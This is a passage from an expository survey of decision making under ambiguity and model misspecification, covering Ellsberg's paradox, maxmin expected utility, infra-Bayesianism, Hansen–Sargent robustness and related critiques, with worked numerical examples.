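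A weaker condition than a grain of truth is that the prior give positive weight to every neighbourhood of the true distribution. This is enough for the posterior to converge to the truth when the data can take only finitely many values, as with coins and dice. Diaconis and Freedman (1986), in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates*, explain why it is not enough when the data can take infinitely many values. A finite sample carries information about only finitely many of them, and a prior with strong assumptions about the rest can outweigh that information. In one example, the data follow a geometric distribution with parameter 1/4, and the prior gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of that distribution. The posterior nonetheless converges, with probability one, to certainty that the parameter is 3/4. Freedman had proved in 1963, in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in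 the Discrete Case*, that for any wrong distribution, some prior meeting the condition makes the posterior converge to it.

The problem is worse because the agent does not expect it. A theorem of Joseph Doob implies that any Bayesian assigns prior probability one to eventually learning the truth, because the cases where learning fails have prior probability zero.

Some Bayesians answered that nobody would use a prior like Freedman's. Diaconis and Freedman responded with a prior that a practising Bayesian had proposed for estimating the centre of a symmetric distribution of measurement errors. For certain error distributions with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate never converges to the centre, though the ordinary mean or median would. In large samples, the Bayesian estimate is near one wrong value about half the time and near that value's mirror image the other half.

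Wide priors can still work. Diaconis and Freedman describe families of priors that find the truth in the infinite case, and Esponda and Pouzo cite a 1965 theorem of Lorraine Schwartz that guarantees learning, given a further testing condition, if the prior gives positive weight to the set of distributions within any given KL divergence of the truth. Diaconis and Freedman also accept that someone who really holds a sharp prior should use it. They worry about problems with very many parameters, where people pick a prior for mathematical convenience and its arbitrary details can outweigh any amount of data. They recommend a "what if" check, which involves inventing some data, computing the posterior, and revising the prior if the result looks wrong. The uniform prior over a coin's bias fails this check on the doubling runs, but only someone who had already thought of doubling runs would test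 it on them.

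## Maxmin expected utility: deciding with a set of priors

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that no single prior can explain, however wide it is. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and a winning bet pays $100. Ellsberg expected most people to prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, and a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow".

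If people based these choices on probabilities, preferring red to black would mean that they considered red more likely than black. They would then also consider red-or-yellow more likely than black-or-yellow, because yellow adds the same probability to both, yet they prefer to bet on black-or-yellow. The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, since the two comparisons differ only in what a yellow ball pays.

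In most experiments since then, a majority of subjects have chosen as Ellsberg expected, at least when they stood to win money. But Hill (2018) notes in *Decision under Uncertainty* that when people choose between an urn of known composition and one of unknown composition, they tend to prefer the unknown urn if there are ten possible colours instead of two.

### The axioms and the theorem

In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, article 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information about such an urn to form a prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set.

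An act in this framework assigns each state a lottery with known probabilities, which makes it possible to mix acts. A half-and-half mixture of f and g gives, in each state, a fair coin toss between what f gives there and what g gives there. A constant act gives the same lottery in every state. The six axioms are:

- Weak order: the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, as in Savage's theory.
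- Certainty-independence: the agent prefers f to g if and only if it prefers a mixture of f with a constant act to the same mixture of g with that constant act.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse than g.
- Monotonicity: if f gives something at least as good as g does in every state, then f is at least as good as g.
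- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between f and g, any mixture of the two is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent among all acts.

The usual independence axiom, which serves as the sure-thing principle here, allows mixing with any act. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give a simple reason to restrict it. Suppose f pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other, g does the reverse, and an agent who knows nothing about the states is indifferent between them. Mixing g half-and-half with f removes all the ambiguity, while mixing f with itself removes none, so the agent can sensibly prefer the mixture that hedges. A constant act can't hedge, so the example doesn't count against certainty-independence.

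The theorem is that a preference satisfies the first five axioms if and only if there are a utility function u and a closed, convex set C of probabilities (a credal set) such that the agent ranks every act f by

min over P in C of ∫ u(f) dP.

The utility is unique up to the choice of zero and unit, and non-degeneracy makes C unique.

The proof constructs C from the preferences. On constant acts, certainty-independence amounts to von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom, which supplies u. Every other act is as good as some constant act, and the utility of that constant act defines a value I(a), where a lists the act's utilities state by state. By certainty-independence, multiplying the utility in every state by a positive number multiplies I by the same number, and adding c to the utility in every state adds c to I. Uncertainty aversion then gives I(a + b) ≥ I(a) + I(b). These properties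 make I concave, so by a separating hyperplane argument, for each b with I(b) > 0 there is a probability whose expectation equals I(b) at b and is at least I(a) at every other a. C is the closed convex hull of these probabilities, and I is the lowest expectation over C.

In Ellsberg's urn, let p be the probability of black, anywhere from 0 to 2/3, and let winning have utility 1.

| Bet | Expected utility | Lowest value | Where it occurs |
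|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 | every p |
| Black | p | 0 | p = 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1 − p | 1/3 | p = 2/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | every p |

The agent makes both of Ellsberg's choices. It also prefers a fair coin toss between a bet on black and a bet on yellow to either bet alone. Each bet alone is worth 0 because the urn may contain no balls of that color. The coin toss wins with probability p/2 + (2/3 − p)/2 = 1/3 whatever p is, because no composition of the urn is bad for both bets. This requires the toss to come after the draw, as it does here because an act assigns a lottery to each state. If the toss came first, the agent would end up holding a bet worth 0 whichever way the coin landed.

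### Whose set is it?

The urn's description allows any probability of black from 0 to 2/3, but the theorem doesn't require the agent to use the whole range. An agent whose range for black is 1/4 to 5/12 values the black bet at 1/4 and the red-or-yellow bet at 7/12, and makes the same two choices. Gilboa and colleagues stress that the set of priors in the 1989 paper represents preferences and need not match any set of probabilities the agent has been given.

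This helps answer a common complaint about the rule. If an urn holds black and white balls in unknown proportions, an agent whose set contains every possible proportion would rather bet on black from a second urn with one black ball and 99 white ones. Hill replies that an agent whose probabilities for black run from 0.4 to 0.6 has no such preference.

The agent may use 0.4 because it knows something more about the urn, or because it minds ambiguity less. If two agents have the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when its set of priors contains the other's, so we can't tell from an agent's choices which explanation is right. The set therefore mixes beliefs with tastes, which Savage's theory keeps apart. Hill points out that this matters for public decisions such as climate policy, where experts should supply the facts and society the values.

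Gilboa and colleagues offer a way to tie the set of priors to the evidence. They start from an incomplete ranking, in which the agent prefers f to g only if f does at least as well under every prior in the set. When neither act meets this test, the agent still has to choose. If it then follows a principle they call caution, and never strictly prefers an uncertain act to a constant one unless the uncertain act does at least as well under every prior, the completed ranking is the maxmin rule with the same set. They concede that caution is very demanding. Without it, a maxmin agent may use a smaller set than the evidence supports, even a single prior. This approach also fits Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler's complaint about completeness better than the 1989 axioms, which assume completeness.

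### Learning that the ball is not yellow

An agent that learns has to update the whole set of priors. Under prior-by-prior updating, it applies Bayes' rule to each one. Under maximum-likelihood updating, it keeps only the priors that gave the observed event the highest probability, then applies Bayes' rule to those.

Suppose the agent learns that the ball is not yellow and then chooses between betting on red and betting on black. This news has probability 1/3 + p, so the updated probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which ranges from 1/3 to 1. Prior-by-prior updating makes the bet on red worth 1/3 and the bet on black worth 0. Maximum-likelihood updating keeps only p = 2/3, which makes red worth 1/3 and black worth 2/3.

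| Payoff if yellow | Plan before the news | Choice after, prior by prior | Choice after, maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Red (1/3 against 0) | Red | Black |
| 1 | Black (2/3 against 1/3) | Red | Black |

Each rule overturns one of the two plans. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) show in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* that any update based only on the news must also overturn a plan. An agent with Ellsberg's preferences plans a different choice for each row of the table, but once yellow is ruled out, both rows describe the same decision, so such an update leads to the same choice in both.

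### Are Ellsberg's choices rational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in the final version of their paper, *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), say they think these reversals show the original choices are a mistake. They use much the same embarrassment test of rationality as Gilboa, and argue that Ellsberg's choices look reasonable only until people see the consequences. In their examples, a win is worth 10 units of utility.

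An agent that doesn't foresee its own reversal can end up with a dominated act. Suppose it can take the red-or-yellow bet for free, or pay a small fee to receive 10 if the ball is yellow and otherwise choose whether to bet on red or black. It pays the fee, planning to choose black. After hearing "not yellow" it switches to red, so it ends up with the red-or-yellow bet minus the fee.

An agent that does foresee the reversal would pay up to 3.33 to avoid hearing the news, because committing beforehand gets it black-or-yellow, worth 6.67, while waiting gets it red-or-yellow, worth 3.33.

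The remaining possibility, an agent that always carries out its plans, responds to sunk costs. Suppose it can pay 3 to raise the payoff for yellow from 0 to 10. Paying and then choosing black guarantees an expected net payoff of 3.67, against 3.33 for not paying and choosing red, so it pays and chooses black. At any price above 3.33, it would have kept its money and chosen red. In both cases it faces the same later decision, apart from the money already spent.

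Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain the choices as a sensible habit that people misapply. Someone who offers a bet with hidden odds may well have rigged them, so people learn to be suspicious of such bets, and they remain suspicious in laboratories where nobody can rig the odds.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that a theorist can have any two of three things: unrestricted attitudes to ambiguity, consequentialism (choices depend only on what can still happen) and dynamic consistency (the agent carries out its plans). He agrees that dominated choices are irrational, and defends the agent that foresees it will reverse its plans. In his view, this agent is paying for commitment and does not object to information itself. If it could commit to a plan, information could never hurt it, because it could always plan to ignore the news.

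He adds a case in which the news would be valuable if the agent could commit to a plan. Without the news, the agent can bet only on red-or-yellow or on black alone. With it, the agent could bet on yellow when the ball is yellow and on black otherwise, which is worth 6.67. But the agent knows it would switch from black to red after learning that the ball is not yellow. That leaves it with red-or-yellow, worth 3.33, which it could have had without the news.

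Siniscalchi responds to the embarrassment objection by arguing that theorists should study only preferences that have already survived reflection, so the agent has nothing to be embarrassed about. This is a reasonable method, but it doesn't answer the objection, because Al-Najjar and Weinstein predict that people's ambiguity-averse preferences would not survive reflection. Experiments could test that prediction.

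Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with the critics of the existing theories, but thinks that rational agents should aim for robustness and that this can justify context-dependent choices. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein grant that Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes a belief reasonable. The dynamic examples are strong objections to maxmin as a complete theory of rational choice, but they don't show how an agent without a single prior should choose one.

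### Rectangular sets

Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider proposed the most popular repair in 2003. They keep prior-by-prior updating but allow only rectangular sets of priors. A set is rectangular, for a given sequence of news, if it contains every prior formed by combining one member's probabilities for the news with another member's probabilities after the news. The agent can then find the worst case for the whole problem by finding the worst case at each stage, and it never wants to abandon its plan.

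Ellsberg's set is not rectangular when the news is whether the ball is yellow. One prior (no yellow balls) makes "not yellow" certain. Another (no black balls) makes red certain given "not yellow". A rectangular set has to contain their combination, in which the ball is certainly red, although the agent knows that only a third of the balls are red. With the smallest rectangular set that contains the original one, a bet on black-or-yellow is worth 0 and a bet on red-or-yellow is worth 1/3. The agent is now consistent, but it no longer makes Ellsberg's choice. Rectangularity works well when the agent's ignorance arises stage by stage, but here it means ignoring the only known fact about the urn's composition.

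### Infra-Bayesianism

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed since 2020, uses credal sets and the worst-case rule, as Gilboa and Schmeidler's model does. It adds a prior over credal sets, a different update rule, and bounds on how much the agent loses while it learns.

Each hypothesis is a credal set Cᵢ with a prior weight wᵢ, and the value of an act is

Σ wᵢ · min over P in Cᵢ of E_P[u(f)].

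The agent averages across hypotheses and assumes the worst within each. The weighted combination is itself a credal set, so the agent still follows maxmin at any one moment.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe each element of the agent's belief as a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution, λ a scale and b an offset. Each pair gives an act with payoff f the value λE_μ[f] + b. When the agent observes an event, it updates each pair by restricting μ to that event and adding to b the expected payoff from the outcomes the event rules out. It then rescales the whole set of pairs, which doesn't affect the ranking of acts.

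The offset removes the reversals in Ellsberg's urn. If yellow pays 1 and the agent hears "not yellow", the offset for the prior that gives black probability p is 2/3 − p. Red is then worth 1/3 + (2/3 − p) = 1 − p, which is 1/3 at worst, and black is worth p + (2/3 − p) = 2/3, so the agent chooses black, as planned. If yellow pays 0, the offset is 0 and the agent chooses red, also as planned.

In Siniscalchi's terms, the theory gives up consequentialism. Even after the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, its choice between red and black depends on what a yellow ball would have paid. An infra-Bayesian agent would therefore behave as in the sunk-cost example. Its defenders can answer that it is carrying out the plan it judged best, but they can't also claim that it considers only the remaining possibilities.

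### A bet against a predictor

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* uses a betting game to show how a credal set can help an agent. The game has two yes-or-no questions, each with probability 1/2 of a yes. Omega, a predictor that is good at foreseeing both the answers and its opponent's bets, chooses which question to ask. The opponent can bet on yes, bet on no or refuse to bet. A correct bet wins 1.1 and a wrong one loses 1.

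Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the question or the answer. Whatever single distribution he holds, one of the two answers to the question he faces has a probability of at least 1/2, so betting on it has an expected gain of at least 0.05. He always bets. But his answers to both questions are right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. His true expectation is

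1.1 · 1/4 − 1 · 3/4 = 0.275 − 0.75 = −0.475 a round.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, holds a credal set that covers every way Omega might select the question. For any pattern of bets, some distribution in the set gives a negative expected payoff, while refusing to bet gives 0 under every distribution, so she refuses. A Bayesian could also refuse, by allowing Omega's choice of question to depend on the bet. The essay calls this causal structure odd, but it is accurate when Omega is a good predictor. The example shows that a credal set can protect an agent that lacks the right causal hypothesis, but not that Bayesians must lose.

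### What the learning results show

The mathematical results mostly concern bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") and discovers their payoffs only by trying them. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, attaches an unknown credal set to each arm. In every round an adversary picks any distribution from the chosen arm's set. If V* is the best worst-case expected reward that any arm offers under the true hypothesis, regret after T rounds is

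R_T = T · V* − (expected total reward).

For a large class of these problems, Kosoy found a learner whose regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, so its average regret per round goes to zero. The true hypothesis must still be in the learner's class, but it can be a very partial description, and the adversary controls whatever it leaves unspecified. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) also covers problems with changing states. In one family of hypotheses there, each hypothesis recommends one action per state, gives a lower bound on an expected value if the agent takes that action, and predicts nothing about the other actions.

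The 2024 result did not guarantee that the learner could do its computations in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives such a guarantee for a special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on average outcomes. The learner runs in polynomial time, and its regret also grows as √T up to logarithmic factors, which is the best possible rate. A simpler version of the learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible, enlarges it only when the data require it, and plays the arm with the best worst case over that estimate. Because the estimate starts small, the learner is optimistic about which hypothesis is true, but it assumes the worst outcomes that hypothesis allows. Several small generalizations of the special case are NP-hard, so efficient learning of this kind may not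 extend far.

These guarantees are easier to meet than ordinary ones because they compare the learner's reward with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, not with the reward of the best arm in the actual environment. If that environment is more favorable than the worst case, a learner can have no regret and still miss most of the available reward.

That is a version of the oldest objection to maxmin, that it is too pessimistic. Almost any action might lead to disaster, so an agent that considered every possibility and assumed the worst would have no reason to prefer one action to another. Kosoy replies that infra-Bayesian agents assume the worst only about what they cannot learn. Their prior includes hypotheses that put an upper limit on the chance of disaster, and experience can raise the weight on these hypotheses. A hypothesis under which anything might happen whatever the agent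 does adds the same amount to the value of every option, so it does not affect which option the agent chooses.

Aryal and colleagues tested a small implementation on a problem where the reply matters. One arm pays off 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which arm pays more, but none to whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents below always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

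| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is about a hundred times the Bayesian's. An agent that played the worse arm 99 times, losing 0.4 each time, would have a regret of 39.6. Kosoy's reply doesn't help here, because the designers guarded against the trap instead of assigning it a probability. If they had given the agent ordinary weights for safe and risky worlds, it would have been a Bayesian agent like the others in the table.

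## Hansen and Sargent's robustness: using a model without trusting it

Maxmin expected utility needs a set of priors, but Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem does not specify which set an agent should use. Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent build the set around a single model. Their *Robustness* is about a decision maker who has a statistical model linking decisions to outcomes but can't fully trust it. A central bank, for example, may have a good model of inflation and still suspect that it is slightly wrong in ways the bank can't list. The bank therefore looks for a policy that works tolerably well under every model close to its own.

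### A game against nature

The agent has a model q, called the approximating model. The agent chooses an act f, and then an imaginary opponent called nature chooses the distribution p that generates the outcome, aiming to minimize the agent's expected utility. Hansen and Sargent limit nature's choice in two ways, both based on KL(p‖q), the relative entropy of p with respect to q.

In the constraint version, nature must stay within a ball of radius η around the model, so the agent solves

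max over f of min over p with KL(p‖q) ≤ η of E_p[u(f)].

This is the maxmin rule with the ball as the credal set. In the multiplier version, nature can choose any distribution but pays the agent θ for each nat of relative entropy:

max over f of min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ · KL(p‖q) }.

A low θ puts only a small penalty on distortions, so it represents a fearful agent. The agent doesn't have to believe that nature is actually malevolent. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, quotes Hansen, Sargent and coauthors, who describe nature's malevolence as the agent's "tool for analyzing the fragility of alternative decision rules".

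Nature's problem in the multiplier version has an exact solution. Let Z = E_q[exp(−u/θ)], and let p* be the distribution that multiplies the model's probability of each outcome by exp(−u/θ)/Z. This tilt shifts probability towards outcomes with low utility. Substituting p* into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every p,

E_p[u] + θ · KL(p‖q) = −θ log Z + θ · KL(p‖p*).

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = p* and positive otherwise. So nature chooses p*, and the act is worth

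−θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)].

Suppose the model gives an even chance of utility 0 or 1, and θ = 1. The good outcome gets weight 0.5 · exp(−1) = 0.184 and the bad one gets 0.5, so the worst-case chance of the good outcome is 0.184/0.684 = 0.269. The robust value is −log 0.684 = 0.380, the sum of 0.269 in expected utility and a penalty of 0.111. This agent would prefer a sure utility of 0.4 to the gamble.

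| θ | Worst-case chance of the good outcome | Robust value |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.488 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.380 |
| 0.25 | 0.018 | 0.169 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 0 |

As θ grows, the agent comes to trust its model completely. As θ shrinks, the value falls towards the lowest utility possible under the model. It can't fall further, because relative entropy is infinite for any distribution that gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under the model. The agent therefore takes no precautions against such events, however little it trusts its model.

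A constraint agent with η = 0.111 faces the same worst case as the multiplier agent with θ = 1, but values the gamble at 0.269 because it doesn't add the penalty to its expected utility. In *Robustness and Uncertainty Aversion* (2002), Hansen, Sargent and colleagues prove that for every η some θ leads to the same decision. That θ is the rate at which worst-case expected utility falls as η increases.

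The match holds only for one decision problem at a time. If the good outcome is worth 2, the constraint agent's worst-case chance stays at 0.269 and its value doubles to 0.538. The multiplier agent becomes more cautious as the stakes rise. Its worst-case chance falls to 0.119, and its value rises only from 0.380 to 0.566.

### How much to fear

In *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk*, Anderson, Hansen and Sargent (2003) choose θ by asking which model errors the agent's data could have exposed. They imagine a statistician who has as much data as the agent and uses a likelihood-ratio test to guess whether the approximating model or the worst-case model for a given θ generated it. The detection-error probability is the average of the test's two error rates. The models are indistinguishable when this probability is 50%. If it is only 1%, the agent is worrying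 about an error that its data would almost certainly have revealed.

In the example above, the statistician has to distinguish a chance of 0.5 from a chance of 0.269. The error probability is 22% after ten observations and under 5% after fifty, so θ = 1 is reasonable for an agent with ten observations but hard to defend for one with fifty. Someone still has to choose an acceptable error probability, but people have better intuitions about that than about θ.

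Anderson and colleagues argue that collecting enough data to rule out the relevant alternatives would take so long that an agent who discounts the future treats its doubts as permanent. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires nature's distribution to agree with the model about what is possible over the whole infinite future, and Hansen and colleagues require agreement only over finite stretches of time.

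### Fifty times too cautious?

The best-known application concerns share prices. In postwar US data, stocks returned an average of 2.27% a quarter and safe assets 0.32%. In 2000 Thomas Tallarini showed that a standard model could match this gap, but only if consumers had a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 50, or higher still if consumption fluctuates around a fixed trend. Robert Lucas objected that nobody had found such high risk aversion in people's portfolios or insurance deductibles.

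QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* recomputes the answer that Francisco Barillas, Hansen and Sargent gave in 2009. Their consumer has a risk aversion of only 1 but doubts a model in which consumption growth averages 0.495% a quarter with a standard deviation of 0.5%. With 235 quarters of data, a detection-error probability of 10% gives θ = 5.98, and the worst case lowers average growth to 0.411%. The difference is hard to notice from quarter to quarter, but it leaves consumption about 18% lower after sixty years.

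This consumer prices assets like someone who trusts the model and has a risk aversion of 34. That explains an excess return of at most 0.17 per unit of standard deviation, while stocks returned 0.25, so moderate doubts explain around two thirds of the premium. Explaining all of it requires a detection-error probability of about 3%, which is harder to justify.

The calculation also changes what economists infer about welfare. At the 10% setting, the consumer would give up 0.25% of consumption to remove the risk in the model and 8.7% to remove doubts about the model.

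With θ fixed, this consumer's doubts add the same premium in good times and bad. In Hansen and Sargent (2010), the consumer chooses among models as well as distrusting them, which makes the premium rise in bad times. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that applications of this kind usually assume the approximating model is true, so the agent's fears are "just in his head". The results are therefore evidence about whether people behave as if they had such doubts, not about whether the doubts help someone whose model is wrong.

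### Variational preferences

In 2006 Fabio Maccheroni, Massimo Marinacci and Aldo Rustichini found a family that contains both the maxmin and the multiplier rules. A variational agent values an act at

min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + c(p) },

where c(p) is a cost that is never negative and is zero for at least one distribution. If c is zero on a credal set and infinite elsewhere, this is maxmin. If c(p) = θ · KL(p‖q), it is the multiplier rule.

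The family comes from weakening certainty-independence, one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms. Suppose an agent ranks two acts after mixing each with the same constant act. The weaker axiom requires the ranking to stay the same if a different constant act is used, but lets it change if the proportions of the mixture change. The agent's caution can therefore depend on the stakes, as it did when the good outcome's utility doubled.

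Tomasz Strzalecki showed in 2011 that multiplier preferences are the members of this family that satisfy Savage's sure-thing principle. They satisfy it because ranking acts by −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)] is the same as ranking them by E_q[−exp(−u/θ)]. The second expression is a sum over states, so any state in which two acts agree cancels out when they are compared. A multiplier agent with one model therefore doesn't make Ellsberg's choices. If its model gives each colour in the urn a probability of 1/3, it is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black.

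### Sims's objections

In *Pitfalls of a Minimax Approach to Model Uncertainty* (2001), Sims objects to advising central banks to use worst-case reasoning. Such reasoning may describe how people behave, but it violates the sure-thing principle, and he expects policymakers to abandon it once they see the consequences. An agent that applies it anew to each choice is also open to a Dutch book.

Suppose an agent with θ = 1 holds a bet on heads and a bet on tails, each worth 1 if it wins, so it is sure to get 1. If it considers each bet alone, it values each at 0.38 and will sell both for 0.4 apiece, a certain loss of 0.2. But a multiplier agent that considers both bets together refuses the first sale, because it would be left with only 0.4 plus a bet worth 0.38. Given Strzalecki's result, Sims's criticism counts against maxmin in general but not against the multiplier rule with a fixed model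 and θ.

His other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that the papers he discusses guard against small errors in a model's coefficients while making dogmatic assumptions about bigger questions, such as whether inflation affects output in the long run. They also ignore the danger of a deflationary spiral once interest rates reach zero. If the approximating model is badly wrong, the truth may lie far outside any set of models that are hard to distinguish from it, and talk of robustness may make the bank less likely to look beyond that set.

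Sims would keep worst-case calculations to check priors. Hansen and colleagues show that, when the order of moves in the game doesn't matter, the robust decision is also the best one for a Bayesian whose prior is the worst-case distribution. One can therefore compute that prior and judge whether it is believable. Kuester and Wieland (2005), in *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, did this with four models that the European Central Bank uses. The policy with the best worst case lowered expected performance only moderately, but the priors that would justify it put heavy weight on one of the four models.

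The worst-case prior explains only the decision it was computed for, though. The agent with θ = 1 acts as if heads had probability 0.269 when valuing a bet on heads, and 0.731 when valuing a bet on tails. A Bayesian who assigned heads a probability of 0.269 would value the bet on tails at 0.731, whereas this agent values it at 0.38.

The multiplier agent ranks acts by the expectation of a more sharply curved utility function, so a different critic could say that it is merely averse to risk. The two descriptions are equivalent for asset prices, and QuantEcon gives the matching risk aversion as 1 + 1/((1 − β)θ), where β is the consumer's discount factor. Bets with known odds can distinguish them. An agent that is only risk-averse values a bet on a coin it knows to be fair the same as a bet on an event that its model gives a probability of one half. The multiplier agent tilts only the probabilities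 that come from its model, so it values the first bet at 0.5 and the second at 0.38.

### Several models, none of them trusted

One response to Sims's complaint about big errors is to start from several quite different models. Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, give axioms for an agent with a set Q of "structured" models, each of which it has some scientific reason to use and none of which it thinks is exactly right. All other distributions are "unstructured", and the agent uses them only to test how badly an act could go. In the main special case, an act is worth

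min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + θ · min over q in Q of KL(p‖q) },

which equals the lowest multiplier value, −θ log E_q[exp(−u/θ)], over the models in Q.

They derive this rule the way Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues derived maxmin, by using caution to complete an incomplete ranking. Here, though, the incomplete ranking compares the acts' multiplier values under each structured model instead of their expected utilities.

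Ellsberg's urn shows how the two kinds of doubt combine. The table uses θ = 1 and assigns a win a utility of 1. The single model assigns each colour a probability of 1/3, and the set contains every possible composition of the urn.

| Bet | One model, distrusted | Set of models, trusted (maxmin) | Set of models, distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.237 | 0.333 | 0.237 |
| Black | 0.237 | 0 | 0 |
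| Red or yellow | 0.547 | 0.333 | 0.237 |
| Black or yellow | 0.547 | 0.667 | 0.547 |

The agent again makes Ellsberg's choices once it has a set of models. It now doubts even the statement that a third of the balls are red, which lowers the value of the red bet from 0.333 to 0.237.

Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues also prove that if their agent satisfies certainty-independence, it must follow the maxmin rule over Q and ignore everything outside Q. On this reading, Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent dislikes not knowing which of its models is right, but doesn't fear that they are all wrong. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues take Q as given, so a central bank still has to think of the deflationary spiral before it can include one in Q. They also have the agent commit to a plan at the start, which leaves open how the agent's fear should change as evidence comes in.

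### Fear that depends on the evidence

Lanzani addresses that question. His agent has a prior over its structured models, updates it by Bayes' rule, and averages the multiplier values of an act across the models instead of taking the lowest. Its concern for misspecification, 1/θ, depends on how well the models have fitted so far. In the central case, after t periods,

1/θ = LLR/(c · t),

where LLR is the log of how many times more likely the data are under the best alternative outside the agent's theories than under its own best model. The constant c sets how much misfit the agent tolerates.

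Lanzani uses a coin example to show why a Bayesian should want this. The coin lands heads with probability 0.6, but the agent considers only two models, in which that probability is 0.9 or 0.4. On each toss, the agent can stay out or bet on heads or tails, winning or losing 1. The 0.4 model is closer to the truth (its divergence is 0.081, against 0.311 for the 0.9 model), so a Bayesian comes to believe it, bets on tails and loses an average of 0.2 per toss. For Lanzani's agent, 1/θ settles at 0.081/c. This agent prefers staying out to betting on tails once 1/θ exceeds log 1.5, about 0.405, so it stops betting if c is below 0.2.

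If the agent settles on one action, which action it is depends on whether the agent's models can explain the results and on how the agent reacts if they can't.

| Agent | Reaction to poor fit | Long-run rule |
|---|---|---|
| Has a model that is right about its chosen action | Concern fades | Expected utility |
| Misspecified and lenient | Concern becomes negligible relative to LLR/t | Expected utility, using the best-fitting models (a Berk–Nash equilibrium) |
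| Misspecified and "statistically sophisticated" | Concern stays proportional to LLR/t | Robust control, with 1/θ equal to the best models' divergence from the truth divided by c |
| Misspecified and demanding | Concern outgrows LLR/t, as with LLR/√t | Maxmin over everything its models consider possible |

The demanding agent treats early failures as a statistician would treat long-run ones, a mistake that psychologists call belief in the law of small numbers. Lanzani argues for the proportional rule because, with a suitable c, it earns nearly the best guaranteed payoff even when the models are wrong, and does nearly as well as the best action when one of them is almost right. Rules that are always more lenient or always more demanding lack one of these two properties in some problems. His proof requires that the same model fit best whatever the agent does, which excludes bandit problems.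 The suitable c also varies from problem to problem.

An agent's behaviour doesn't have to settle down. Lanzani describes a central bank whose models leave out the fact that an aggressive monetary policy makes inflation more variable. Under a conservative policy the models fit well, so the bank's concern fades and the aggressive policy starts to look attractive. Once the bank adopts it, the models fit badly, its concern rises and it returns to the conservative policy. If c is small enough, neither policy can last. The bank has little reason to break the cycle, because in the long run it becomes almost indifferent between the two policies and can't predict exactly when it will switch.

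More concern that a model is wrong doesn't always lead to better decisions. A firm that wrongly believes its output doesn't affect the price produces too much. Doubting its model leads it to produce less, which helps. But a buyer who doesn't realize that sellers ask more for better goods bids too low, and doubting the model can lower the bid further.

The agent's test also detects only some kinds of error. Lanzani assumes, in the alternative models too, that each action's results are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The Laplace forecaster facing runs of doubling length already considers every fixed bias, so no such alternative fits better, LLR stays at zero and the forecaster never becomes concerned. In Hansen and Sargent's framework, nature can make one toss depend on another. If the agent's model is a fair coin, nature needs log 2, or 0.69 nats, of relative entropy per toss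 to produce the doubling sequence, so the agent has some protection against it but never learns the pattern.

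## Berk–Nash equilibrium: learning from models that leave out the truth

Esponda and Pouzo study an agent that, unlike Hansen and Sargent's, does not doubt its models, although all of them are wrong. Their theory starts from Berk's theorem that such an agent's beliefs settle on the models with the smallest KL divergence from the truth.

### Berk's theorem

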